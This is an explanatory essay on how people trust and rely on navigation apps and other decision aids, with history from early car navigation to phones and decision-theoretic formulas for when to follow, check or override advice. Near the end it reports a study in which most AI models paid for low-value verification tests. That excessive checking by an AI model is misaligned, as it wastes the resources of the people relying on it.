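# How people came to rely on automated navigation and other decision aids

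## Decision aids, trust and reliance

A decision aid is a device or program that recommends an action that a person is free to reject. The navigation app on a driver's phone is probably the most familiar example. Ships and aircraft carry others, and doctors, judges and managers consult software that recommends a diagnosis, a ruling or a hire. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, ask when users follow such advice, when they should, and why the two differ.

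A driver is looking for the hospital in a town she half knows. At a junction, her phone shows an arrow to the left, but a road sign suggests that the hospital is to the right, and she has a few seconds to decide.

### From advice to action

A phone uses a map, an estimate of the car's position and traffic data to compute a route and display the next turn. An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its advice is correct, but this figure means little unless we know how correctness was measured. A left turn may be the shorter way but also the slower one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A program recommends the left path because it is shorter. The advice is correct if measured by distance, but the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures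 their head. Road navigation advice is easier to judge because anyone can measure distance and travel time, but a driver still cannot take both roads and compare them.

Next she has to notice the arrow. If she is watching a cyclist and misses it, she may turn right without having rejected the arrow's direction. The handbook chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) puts failures of this sort in a separate category. Some bad choices about automation come from recognition errors, in which the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available, and others from appraisal errors, in which the operator misjudges what each option is worth. Action errors occur later, in the choice itself.

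After noticing the arrow, she weighs it against the sign and what she remembers of the town. Three expectations affect how she does this. Her perceived reliability is the share of the phone's advice that she believes is correct. Her trust is her expectation that the phone will help her achieve her goal when she cannot be sure of the outcome. Her self-confidence is her expectation that she can do the task well without the phone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tests the hypothesis that people follow an aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

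If she then turns left, she has complied with the phone's advice. Compliance means carrying out a particular piece of advice, and a compliance rate is the share of advice that a person carries out. If she turns right because she prefers her own reading of the junction, that is an override. Reliance also requires that the aid's advice determine what the person does, as shown by behaviour rather than stated opinion. If the sign had pointed left as well, she would have complied with the phone without relying on it, because she would have gone left anyway.

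Finally, she may or may not learn whether the advice was right. If she finds the street closed, she knows at once that it was wrong. But if she reaches the hospital in eight minutes, she still doesn't know whether the other road would have taken six. Calibration, the match between perceived and actual reliability, depends heavily on this last step, which is rather unreliable.

With practice, people can come to rely on an aid without first forming their own judgement. This settled reliance is called deference. A driver defers when she no longer asks herself which way she would go and turns where the arrow points. Deference may be sensible if the aid is good, but it can lead to automation bias, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to report, because the user relies on the aid instead of checking.

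### Why a high compliance rate proves little

In this invented example, three drivers, Ines, Karl and Maud, pass the same 100 junctions using the same phone for directions. Each junction offers two roads, one of them right. The phone's directions are right at 90 junctions. Without the phone, all three drivers would make the same choices and be right at 80. Ines follows every direction, while Karl and Maud each reject six.

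| | Advice right (90 junctions) | Advice wrong (10 junctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Sound compliance: Ines 90, Karl 87, Maud 89 | Over-reliance: Ines 10, Karl 7, Maud 5 |
| Rejected | Under-reliance: Ines 0, Karl 3, Maud 1 | Sound override: Ines 0, Karl 3, Maud 5 |

Ines and Karl each take ten wrong turns and Maud takes six, but ranking them by compliance rate would put Ines first, at 100%, and Karl and Maud equal second, at 94%. A compliance rate adds up the top row of the table and ignores the difference between the columns, which distinguishes good reliance from bad.

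Over-reliance is following advice that one would do better to reject, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that one would do better to follow. The labels in the table rely on hindsight, so they can be harsh. At four of the five junctions where Maud followed a wrong arrow, her own judgement also favoured the wrong road, so she had no reason to override the arrow. The labels are a fair way to record what happened, but fair criticism of a driver has to start from what she could have known at the junction.

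### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

The standard account of trust in this field is *Trust in automation* (2004), by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They found that earlier writers had defined trust in incompatible ways: as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the resulting state of vulnerability. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

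They placed that attitude in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in the sequence and reliance at the end. A researcher who measures trust by reliance can misjudge it, because circumstances also affect reliance. A driver may trust her phone completely and still miss the turn because a lorry is blocking the lane, while another may think poorly of his phone but follow it because it is dark and there are no signs.

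Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately, and trust is harder to measure. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods into questionnaires, observations of behaviour, and physiological recordings. They stress that researchers can only infer trust from these measures, not observe it directly. A single rating given after a drive also misses how trust rose and fell along the way. Behaviour is easier to count, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* contains an argument for using behaviour alone. But a count of actions doesn't show why people acted as they did. Low reliance might come from distrust, a heavy workload, or the user's justified belief that they can do better than the aid.

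Some human-factors authors use "reliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divided responses to a warning system into "compliance" and "reliance". Wiczorek and Meyer explain compliance as acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance as refraining from action when it stays silent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the percentage of the aid's "target present" indications that the screener confirms, and reliance as the percentage of its "no target" indications that the screener accepts. A driver relies on a phone in this narrower sense by staying on the main road because it has announced no turn. Reliance in the broad sense, letting the aid determine what one does, covers both responses.

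### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field four terms that it still uses, including "use", "misuse" and "disuse". "Use" means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance on automation, which can involve poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or under-use, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most alarms are false and operators start to ignore them.

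Parasuraman and Riley's last term, "abuse", describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks remain. For example, a delivery firm might give its couriers an app that shows only the next arrow, without a map, and then blame them for failing to spot bad routes. Parasuraman and Riley argue that decisions designers and managers make long before anyone uses a system can promote both misuse and disuse.

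Lee and See connect this pair to trust. If one plots a person's trust against what the automation can actually do, good calibration is the diagonal. Above it lies overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it distrust, which may lead to disuse. (Strictly, they compare capability with trust, where the definition of calibration given earlier compares it with perceived reliability. The belief is one of the things on which the attitude rests.)

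Trust that matches capability on average is not enough, so they add two further properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a driver's phone navigates well in one country and badly in the next, but she trusts it only slightly less after crossing the border, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the phone's route but doubt its arrival time. If her trust has high temporal specificity, she might trust the phone less while the town is digging up its main street this week, and as much as before once the work is over.

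Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support such finely adjusted trust, which are performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a driver, these are the phone's record of good turns, some understanding of where its map and traffic data come from, and a view of whose interests the route is meant to serve. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on more than one of these. A driver who knows only that the phone has been right twenty times running has no other reason to trust it after the first bad turn, but one who knows that the map is older than the new bypass can attribute the error to that and go on trusting the phone elsewhere.

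### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Trust ratings and compliance rates do not show whether people rely on an aid at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI advice that tried to measure this objectively, and finds three approaches in use and little consensus among them.

Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which is in effect the two-by-two table. Researchers compare the final decision with the advice and count how often people accepted wrong advice or refused correct advice. They cannot tell from this whether someone who followed correct advice judged it well or would have made the same choice anyway. Of the 87 times Karl followed correct advice, 74 were at junctions where he would have taken the same road without it.

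Another ten used a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The participant first decides alone, then sees the advice, then may revise. The method counts only the cases in which exactly one of the two, person or aid, started out right. "Relative AI reliance" is how often a person who began wrong switches to the aid's correct answer. "Relative self-reliance" is how often a person who began right keeps that answer despite wrong advice. Of the 100 junctions, 16 test the first and 6 test the second. Ines scores 16 out of 16 and 0 out of 6, which shows that she took the aid's answer in all 22 cases, right or wrong. Karl scores 13 and 3, and Maud scores 15 and 5.

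The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view, which classes every combination of first decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental, to capture how the technology influences its user. Many of the 22 studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure takes into account whether the advice was right. They also object to trust ratings, since people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

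All these counts treat reliance as right or wrong case by case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from probabilities instead. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(final choice = aid's advice | aid's advice ≠ person's own view)

and leave out the cases of agreement, in which the idea has no meaning. The appropriate level is the one that a perfectly rational decision-maker would show, given the same information and a choice between the two recommendations. Over-reliance is a level above that, under-reliance a level below it.

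The invented drivers disagree with the phone at 22 junctions. Suppose that fresh roadworks are visible at six of these, and that the driver is right at five of the six. At the other 16, the phone is right 15 times. A rational driver, such as Maud, would override the phone only at the roadworks. Her reliance level would be 16/22, or about 73%, and she would take the right road 94 times. The baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the phone (90 right) or always ignoring it (80 right). A driver's own judgement can therefore improve on the phone by at most four junctions.

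Ines and Karl both forfeit all four, but for different reasons. Ines's reliance level of 100% is too high, and Guo and colleagues would call her shortfall "reliance loss". Karl's level of 73% is exactly right, but only three of his six overrides are at roadworks. The other three are at junctions where the phone was right, so his shortfall is "discrimination loss". The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A person who misjudges how often the aid is right may only need to be shown its accuracy. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, or does not bother to, may need better displays, stronger incentives, or a prompt to stop and think.

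Benk and Sokol object that this framework works only once someone has settled what counts as a good outcome. This limitation doesn't matter for 100 junctions with one right road each, but it would matter for a driver who has not decided whether she wants the quick road or the quiet one.

Deference causes a different difficulty, because a driver who defers forms no view of her own and so there are no disagreements with the aid to count. Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction and also consult the aid, and in 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people decided first and saw the advice afterwards. Asking the driver to write down her choice before the arrow appears would make her take the step she had skipped. Researchers have to look for deference in other ways, for instance by watching what she does when the arrow is plainly wrong.

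## How drivers came to follow route guidance, 1981 to today

The first car navigation devices showed drivers where they were but left them to choose the route. Engineers later added recommended routes, spoken directions and live traffic, and phones eventually offered all of this for free. Researchers recorded at several points how often drivers used the new devices, but less often whether drivers followed the directions.

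### Finding the car on the map

Honda introduced the Electro Gyrocator in Japan in 1981, as an option on the Accord. It worked by dead reckoning, which means calculating the car's position from the distance and direction travelled since its last known position. A sensor measured how far the car had gone, and a helium-filled gyroscope detected how far it had turned. The driver placed a transparent map over a small screen and set the starting point, and a spot of light then traced the car's path under the map.

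If x is the car's position east of the starting point, y its position north, d the distance since the last reading and θ the heading measured clockwise from north, each update is

x(new) = x(old) + d sin θ

y(new) = y(old) + d cos θ

Each position is calculated from the one before, so errors accumulate. A heading error of one degree puts the estimated position about 175 metres off after 10 kilometres, which is enough to show the car on the wrong street in a city.

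The Navigator, released in 1985 by the Californian company Etak, limited this error by map matching. It held a digital street map on cassette tapes, and its program assumed that the car was on one of the streets. For example, dead reckoning might place the car 40 metres east of any road as it turned sharply left. If only one nearby junction allowed such a turn, the program moved the car's estimated position to that junction, which removed the error. The method works less well where two parallel streets have similar bends and junctions, because the car's track fits both.

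The Navigator marked the destination on its map, but the driver had to choose the roads. Neither it nor the Gyrocator recommended an action, so neither was a decision aid in the sense used here. The Navigator cost about $1,400, and few private drivers bought one.

### The Berlin trial

At the end of the 1980s, drivers in Berlin tried a route guidance device in a trial called LISB, which the German research ministry and the Berlin Senate paid for. Infrared beacons at junctions collected travel times from passing cars and sent back recommended routes, which appeared on the dashboard as directions for each turn.

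In *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, Bonsall and Joint (1991) analysed questionnaires from participants in the LISB trial. Although these drivers were highly committed to the trial, they used the equipment less over time. On regular journeys, they often ignored the advice and had a low opinion of the routes. They used the equipment much more, and thought better of it, when looking for a new address or driving in an unfamiliar district. Overall, LISB had changed their driving little.

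*User Perceived Benefits with Navigation Systems* (Commeignes, 1991) reports early results from the same trial that show a similar split. Most users who knew a route seldom or never felt that LISB saved them time on it, while most who did not know the route felt that it always or almost always did.

One explanation is that the two groups were comparing the advice with different things. A commuter who has driven to work 200 times has tried the alternatives and knows which traffic lights are slow, so her self-confidence is high and probably justified. A stranger to the area would otherwise be reading a paper map at the roadside, so almost any competent route is an improvement. His praise is weaker evidence about the quality of the routes than the commuter's complaints, because he never learns how long a local driver would have taken. But the commuter may also be wrong. To find out which of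 two roads is quicker on a given morning, researchers would have to send a car down each rather than rely on a questionnaire.

### TravTek in Orlando

General Motors supplied 100 cars for TravTek, a trial that ran in Orlando, Florida, in 1992 and 1993. Each had a computer that logged every button the driver pressed. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *TravTek Global Evaluation and Executive Summary* (1996), the car found its position by combining dead reckoning, map matching and satellite signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS). It then calculated the quickest route itself, with a bias towards major roads and a penalty for turns, and presented the route through a simple display of the next turn, a moving map and a synthesised voice.

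The evaluators could set each car to one of three configurations. "Services" offered a directory of hotels, restaurants and attractions, but no directions. "Navigation" added route planning and guidance, using a standard speed for each class of road at all times of day. "Navigation Plus" also used live traffic information, which a control centre broadcast once a minute. Comparing the configurations showed what the directions and the traffic information each added.

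Most of the drivers were visitors who rented a TravTek car for a few days. A smaller group of Orlando residents, chosen partly because they drove more than average, kept one for about two months. *TravTek Evaluation Rental and Local User Study* (Inman, Fleischman and colleagues, 1996) examined the logs of both groups. Visitors whose cars offered guidance used it to plan a route on 55% of their trips. The share was lower among visitors who made more trips, but it stayed above 42% even for those who made 40 or more. Residents planned a route on 42% of their trips (4,483 of 10,595), and did so less in the second month than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or visitors may have learned their way around. Frequent drivers may also have been making short trips that needed no directions.

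The logs show that a driver had loaded a route but not that she followed it, so these percentages are not compliance rates.

The drivers liked the directions. Asked on a scale from one to six whether TravTek had helped them find their way, visitors with guidance averaged about 5.3 and residents 5.4. Visitors in the Services cars, which gave no directions, averaged a nearly neutral 3.4, so the high ratings were probably not just politeness. Residents also tended to believe that they had saved time. Their ratings on that question averaged 4.5, and having live traffic information in the car made no difference.

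The evaluators could check this belief because they had also run an experiment comparing drivers on the same trip. *TravTek Evaluation Yoked Driver Study* (Inman, Sanchez and colleagues, 1995) describes how 222 volunteers drove across Orlando in the evening rush hour. Cars left the same starting point for the same destination at two-minute intervals. In a full set of three, one driver had Navigation Plus, another had Navigation, and the third planned the trip with a paper map or by telephoning a help desk.

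Route guidance saved drivers the most time in planning the trip. The Federal Highway Administration estimates that, across the TravTek trial's experiments, it cut planning for a 20-minute trip by more than seven minutes for visitors and more than four for residents. In a separate experiment with visitors, guidance also cut driving time by more than four minutes, and 7% of the drivers without TravTek never reached the destination.

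In the rush-hour experiment, live traffic information made no significant difference to travel times. The experiment included 67 pairs of drivers in which one had Navigation Plus, which provided live traffic information, and the other had Navigation, which did not. Their travel times did not differ significantly even in the 50 pairs where the traffic information had produced a different route. The cars with live information avoided congestion by taking longer routes on smaller roads, which cancelled out the time they gained.

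The traffic information was also limited. The 100 cars sent in about 45,000 travel-time reports a month for a network of 1,488 stretches of road, or about one report per stretch per day. Road sensors and other sources filled some of the gaps, but accident reports were sparse and usually late. Drivers noticed this and rated the traffic information well below the rest of the system, so on this point their perceptions matched the evaluators' measurements.

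Drivers in the trial also said how much they would pay for a system like the one they had driven. Half of the visitors with guidance named $1,000 or more, and the residents' median was slightly below $1,000. The median for drivers of the Services cars was $500. None of them had to spend the money, so the figures are more reliable as a ranking of the features than as a forecast of sales.

The Federal Highway Administration calls TravTek "very reliable", meaning its subsystems ran more than 96% of the time. That figure does not measure how often its directions were correct. The map needed constant correction as streets changed, and the system sometimes showed the car on a road parallel to the one it was on. The designers put two buttons on the steering wheel, "hop left" and "hop right", so the driver could move the car's symbol back to the correct street.

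Three years after TravTek, Eby and Kostyniuk, in *An On-the-Road Comparison of In-Vehicle Navigation Assistance Systems*, ran a test in which 360 drivers were explicitly free to ignore the recommended route. One group used TetraStar, a GPS device without traffic information. Another used Ali-Scout, which relied on infrared roadside beacons and took account of regular congestion. A third group had typed directions and a map. Drivers with either device took quicker routes than those with paper, and the difference was largest in rush hour. But the researchers had picked each typed route at random from several equally direct ones, so the devices may have done better because they chose better roads, presented the directions better, or both.

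Ali-Scout's drivers got lost more often than TetraStar's and rated their device lower, even though its routes used more information. After a missed turn, when drivers most needed route directions, both devices stopped giving them. TetraStar, like TravTek before it, gave none until the driver pressed a button for a new route. Ali-Scout showed only an arrow pointing towards the destination until the car happened to pass another beacon.

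### Satellites, cheap receivers and phones

Until 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, a policy it called selective availability. The position shown by a civilian receiver could be off by as much as 100 metres and still meet the official standard, an error large enough to confuse one city street with the next. President Clinton ended the policy at the start of May 2000. The error for an ordinary receiver fell to between 10 and 20 metres, and the government described the new signal as up to ten times more accurate.

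Car navigation was already good enough to follow before the satellite signal improved. TravTek had guided thousands of visitors around Orlando, using wheel sensors and map matching to make up for the signal's inaccuracy. The better signal mattered at least as much for cost. A receiver that could find the right street by satellite didn't need a mechanic to connect it to the wheels, so companies could sell a self-contained unit that stuck to the windscreen and moved from car to car. TomTom's GO, introduced in 2004, cost several hundred euros, and by 2009 American shops had basic units for less than $200.

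The newer units also calculated a new route automatically when the driver left the old one. This is partly a convenience, since the driver doesn't have to find a button in heavy traffic, but it also makes the advice easier to ignore. A TravTek driver who preferred her own road for a mile had to ask for help again afterwards, while a driver with automatic rerouting can ignore the device at one junction and get directions again at the next. Automatic rerouting therefore makes people more willing to leave the device on, even though they have less need to follow its directions.

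Maps grew too. TravTek's map covered 3,100 square kilometres around Orlando, with about 74,000 road segments, and the project issued four versions during the trial. By 2016 the navigation app Waze had users in 185 countries. Drivers with older devices had to buy new maps or keep using the old ones, whereas an app downloads new maps automatically.

In October 2009 Google released free turn-by-turn navigation for Android phones in the United States. The phones already had the necessary satellite receiver, screen and data connection, so owners could try the service without buying extra equipment. Two months earlier, Google had begun to estimate speeds on ordinary city roads from the movement of phones running its maps. TravTek had done the same in Orlando with only 100 cars. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi,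 2019) cites Waze's figures for 2016, when that app alone had more than 65 million active users a month. Waze's users also report accidents and closures, information that had reached TravTek late.

With this much data, companies could predict arrival times closely. Google announced in 2020 that its predictions had been accurate for more than 97% of trips, and that a new machine-learning method had reduced inaccurate predictions by up to half in some cities. The 97% figure is hard to interpret because Google did not say in the announcement how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate.

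Unlike most of the information a phone gives, the predicted arrival time is something a driver can check on every trip. If the prediction was 8.42 and she parks at 8.43, she has some reason to be impressed. But this shows only that the estimate for the chosen route was accurate, and another route might have been quicker.

Adoption figures are scattered and count different things. *The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) cites a forecast that car navigation would reach 46.8% of the market in South Korea by 2010. Waze's figure of 65 million counts people worldwide who opened one app. Neither figure measures how many journeys people make with guidance.

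### How often drivers follow the recommended route

Measuring compliance well requires a record of both the route the device recommended and the route the driver took, but many studies have only the route taken. Researchers in Kyoto, for instance, found that drivers tended to leave the best route at junctions with poor signs and near tourist sights. As Samson and Sumi point out, those researchers did not know which route the drivers had meant to take, or whether the drivers were following any guidance.

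Lee and colleagues obtained the logs of a Korean navigation service that used live traffic data. They compared recommended with actual routes for about 26,000 requests made in the Seoul area on one weekday and one Sunday in December 2009. The data are old for such a fast-changing technology, but the companies that run today's apps publish little of this kind, and the study remains one of the clearest measurements of what drivers do on ordinary trips.

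| Compliance rate in Seoul, by length of trip | All trips | Up to 10 km | 10–30 km | Over 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, rush hour | 68% | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| Weekday, other times | 73% | 79% | 68% | 70% |
| Weekend | 69% | 75% | 65% | 68% |

Earlier studies had reported that drivers comply less on short trips, where they know the roads. Lee and colleagues found the reverse. They suggest that people who commute into Seoul from its satellite towns have more reason to depart from the recommended route, because they have to choose where to join a main road and which bridge to take across the Han River.

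Longer trips may also have scored lower because of how compliance was counted. The paper does not specify whether one departure from the route made a whole trip non-compliant. If it did, longer trips would score lower simply because they contain more junctions. A driver with a 98% chance of following each direction would complete a 20-turn trip exactly as recommended only 67% of the time (0.98^20). A compliance rate of about 70% could therefore mean that drivers rejected almost a third of the routes, or that they followed nearly every direction. Trip length can't fully explain the scores, however, because outside the weekday rush hour the longest trips scored slightly higher than medium-length ones.

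Where drivers left the route is more informative than how often they left it. On weekdays they tended to leave it near the start of the trip, taking a different road to reach the main road, apparently because they knew their own neighbourhood. At weekends they tended to leave it near the destination, where the tracks showed them missing motorway exits or heading for the wrong place near a landmark. These weekend drivers had tried to follow the advice and failed, but a plain compliance rate groups them with the commuters who chose a different road.

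On average, drivers travelled 8% further than the recommended distance on weekdays and 4% further at weekends. The longer routes may have been quicker or more pleasant, so the extra distance doesn't show that drivers chose badly.

The Seoul figures also leave out trips on which the driver never requested a route. TravTek recorded how often people requested a route but not how often they followed it. The share of all trips on which drivers follow a device is the request rate multiplied by the compliance rate. If Seoul's drivers had requested a route on half of their trips, a compliance rate of 70% would mean that they followed the device on 35% of all trips. Even this would overstate reliance, because some drivers were given the route they already meant to take.

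Samson and Sumi asked drivers the reasons for these choices. They recruited 17 people, most of them in the Philippines or Japan, who already used navigation apps or built-in systems. The participants recorded their trips with a dashboard camera and captured the app's screen, and the researchers then interviewed them about where they had left the recommended route. Drivers left it at least once on 53 of the 65 recorded trips. On their daily commutes, they mostly did not use or follow the recommended route but still left the app running.

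The drivers were more willing to take the recommendation when the trip was urgent. Otherwise, many preferred a road they knew. They turned down routes with roads that were unfamiliar or seemed unsuitable for driving. They also complained that the app lacked local knowledge and that its advice didn't match their experience of driving the route.

The study's 17 drivers were recruited by word of mouth and social media, so their compliance rate can't be generalized to other drivers. But the recordings show that these drivers departed from the guidance on many unfamiliar trips too. Of the 65 trips, 34 were to places the driver seldom or never visited. Twelve of the 65 had no departure, so at least 22 of those 34 trips included one. A driver in an unfamiliar town may depend on the phone for the route as a whole and still miss a turn, or refuse one that leads down an alley.

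Some of the drivers' complaints arise because they judge routes by a different standard from the app's. Most apps recommend the quickest route by default, but a driver may reject it because the road is narrow and badly lit. In a web survey that Samson and Sumi describe, people named speed as the factor they considered most, but when the researchers showed them a screen with several ways home from work, 49.1% chose the route that used the least fuel and only 18.4% chose the quickest.

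### Accuracy, price and convenience

Accuracy affects whether people accept advice, as Bonsall and Joint found in a simulator and in Berlin. Such controlled experiments are much better evidence of this than the history is. The history also shows that moderate accuracy was enough for drivers new to an area long before satellite positioning could reliably distinguish neighboring streets. Visitors to Orlando in 1992 had a map with errors and a system that sometimes placed the car on the wrong street, yet they loaded a route on more than half of their trips. Commuters had a higher standard, because a device had to beat a route they had refined over years. Live traffic data is the improvement most likely to meet that standard, since a commuter can't know about an accident that happened five minutes ago, but in Orlando the data was too sparse to help.

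As the price fell from $1,000 to nothing, more people could form the habit of using route guidance, but price explains little about how people used the devices they had. The Orlando residents already had TravTek in the car and only had to enter a destination to plan another route. They still planned a route on fewer than half of their trips, and on fewer as the weeks passed. Samson and Sumi's drivers could use their apps for free but mostly chose their own routes to work.

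Convenience is the hardest of the three to measure. Entering an address in a phone is easier than working out a route on paper, and TravTek's largest time saving came from route planning. Voice guidance lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, and visitors to Orlando left the voice on for more than 85% of their driving time. Samson and Sumi mention built-in systems that drivers barely use, some too complicated and others lacking current maps or live traffic, and they see the phone as the alternative these drivers turn to. But a phone with a newer map is more accurate as well as easier to use, so this preference can't be attributed to convenience alone.

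The largest changes also arrived together. Selective availability ended for every receiver on the same night, which left no group of drivers with the old signal for comparison. The price of portable units fell as their maps improved, and Google introduced traffic estimates from phones and free navigation within about two months of each other. Separating these effects would have required giving similar drivers the same device with only one feature changed, as the TravTek evaluation did by turning live traffic information on in some cars and off in others. That comparison tested the traffic information of 1992, so its result is weak evidence of how much drivers gain from traffic information on phones today.

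## When following advice beats one's own judgement

The Berlin commuters who ignored their route guidance and the people who welcomed it in districts they didn't know may both have chosen well. Simple arithmetic shows when advice is worth following.

Let p be the chance that the phone's advice at a junction is right, and q the chance that the driver's own choice would be. L_aid is what she loses by following wrong advice, L_self is what she loses by a wrong choice of her own, and e is the effort of deciding alone, all measured here in minutes. Following has the lower expected cost when

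(1 − p) × L_aid < (1 − q) × L_self + e

On a familiar commute, the phone might be right 95% of the time and the driver 97%, with a wrong road adding ten minutes to the trip. Following the phone would add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes on average. Choosing for herself would add 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 minutes, but it takes effort. She should follow the phone only if avoiding that effort is worth 12 seconds to her, which seems unlikely on a road she drives every day. In a strange city, she might be right only 70% of the time. Her own choices would then add three minutes on average, while the phone's would still add half a minute, so she should follow it even if deciding took no effort.

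The two losses need not be equal. In the unfamiliar city, the phone's mistakes would have to be more than six times as bad as hers (0.30/0.05) for her to do better alone. This could happen, because a driver who is guessing tends to stay on roads that look passable, while a route computed from a faulty map may lead down a farm track.

The choice matters only when driver and phone disagree. If each junction has one right road out of two and their errors are independent, the phone is right in 37% of their disagreements on the commute and in 89% in the strange city. But a driver who disagrees has already made the effort e of judging which road to take, and can save that effort only by following the phone without judging first.

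### When a check is worth making

She could also check the advice before acting on it. If a check costs c and catches a share d of errors, it pays when

c < (1 − p) × d × L

where L is the loss from following wrong advice. This assumes that the check never condemns good advice. With p = 0.95, a ten-minute loss and a check that catches 80% of errors, the right-hand side is 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. A two-second glance at a road sign is worthwhile, but stopping for a minute to study a map is not. A driver who skips the map will sometimes take a wrong turn that she could have avoided, and still save time overall.

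Now suppose the phone directs her across a tidal causeway, and she will drown if its advice is wrong. A crude measure of the loss is forty years of life, or about 21 million minutes. Even if such advice is wrong only once in 100,000 times, the same check is worth 168 minutes of her time, and looking up the tide takes half a minute. The check would be worth making until errors became rarer than about one in 34 million.

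She may also be able to avoid the causeway by driving round the bay, which takes an extra hour.

| Expected cost in minutes | Advice wrong once in 100,000 times | Advice wrong once in 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Cross without checking | 210 | 2,100 |
| Check the tide, then cross if it looks safe | 43 | 420 |
| Drive round the bay | 60 | 60 |

At the higher error rate, checking is much better than crossing blindly, but she should drive round even if the check finds no error, because it misses a fifth of them. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives a general proof of this for AI agents that act on stored information. When declining to act is an option, an imperfect check has no value if the stakes are so low that one would go ahead even after a bad result, or so high that one would hold back even after a good one. Between those limits, the check is worth making only if it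 uses few enough resources.

Checking too much is therefore also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. One test cost 0.30 and reduced the later expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. The models were wrong about whether to test in 28.2% of cases, compared with 10.1% and 4.2% for the decisions at the next two stages.

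Checking also teaches the user something about p, a benefit the inequality leaves out. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes this benefit in a simulation whose users find out whether an AI's answers are correct only when they verify them. So a check that wastes time at one junction may still be worth making in the first week with a new phone.

Designers can make checks more worthwhile by making them easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, distinguishes cues that reduce the effort of verifying an answer from cues that make the answer look more authoritative or complete. A link to the tide table reduces that effort, c. A confident voice may make the system seem more reliable to the driver without changing c.

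### What a contradicting sign should change

The driver looking for the hospital had a phone that pointed left and a road sign that pointed right. Suppose that 1% of the phone's directions are wrong, and that a contradicting sign stands at 80% of the junctions where the phone is wrong and at 5% of those where it is right (perhaps because the hospital has moved and the old signs are still up). Out of 10,000 directions, 100 are wrong, and 80 of those come with a contradicting sign. Of the 9,900 that are right, 495 do too. So when she sees such a sign, the chance that the phone is wrong is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

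Pr(wrong | sign) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

The advice is still probably right, but an error is now 14 times as likely as it was before she saw the sign. If a wrong turn would delay her by ten minutes, a check that catches 80% of errors was worth up to five seconds of her time before and is worth up to 67 seconds now, so she should slow down and ask someone.

If there is nobody to ask, she has to decide whether to override. Let w be the chance that the advice is wrong, given everything she has seen. With two roads, one of them right, she should override when

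w × L_aid > (1 − w) × L_self

If either mistake would delay her by ten minutes, she should overrule the phone only when w, the chance that it is wrong, exceeds 50%. At 14%, she should still turn left. But suppose the left turn leads onto a motorway, where taking it wrongly would delay her by an hour, while refusing it wrongly would delay her by five minutes. The threshold is then 5/65, or about 8%, so she should turn right even though the phone is probably correct. In 86 of 100 such cases the phone would be right, and her choice would look like under-reliance in hindsight.

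A second contradicting sign, independent of the first and with the same error rates, would raise w to 72%, enough to justify an override even when the losses are equal. Independence is a demanding condition, though. Two signs that the council put up from the same old plan don't meet it, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### Weather warnings and false alarms

Meteorologists use a similar threshold in the cost-loss model, which describes a person who can pay C for protection against bad weather or risk losing L. Protection is worth buying when the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L. The main difference from the driver's problem is that the person pays C whether or not the weather turns bad, whereas a driver who overrides the advice is worse off only if the advice was right.

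*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms, but Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three.

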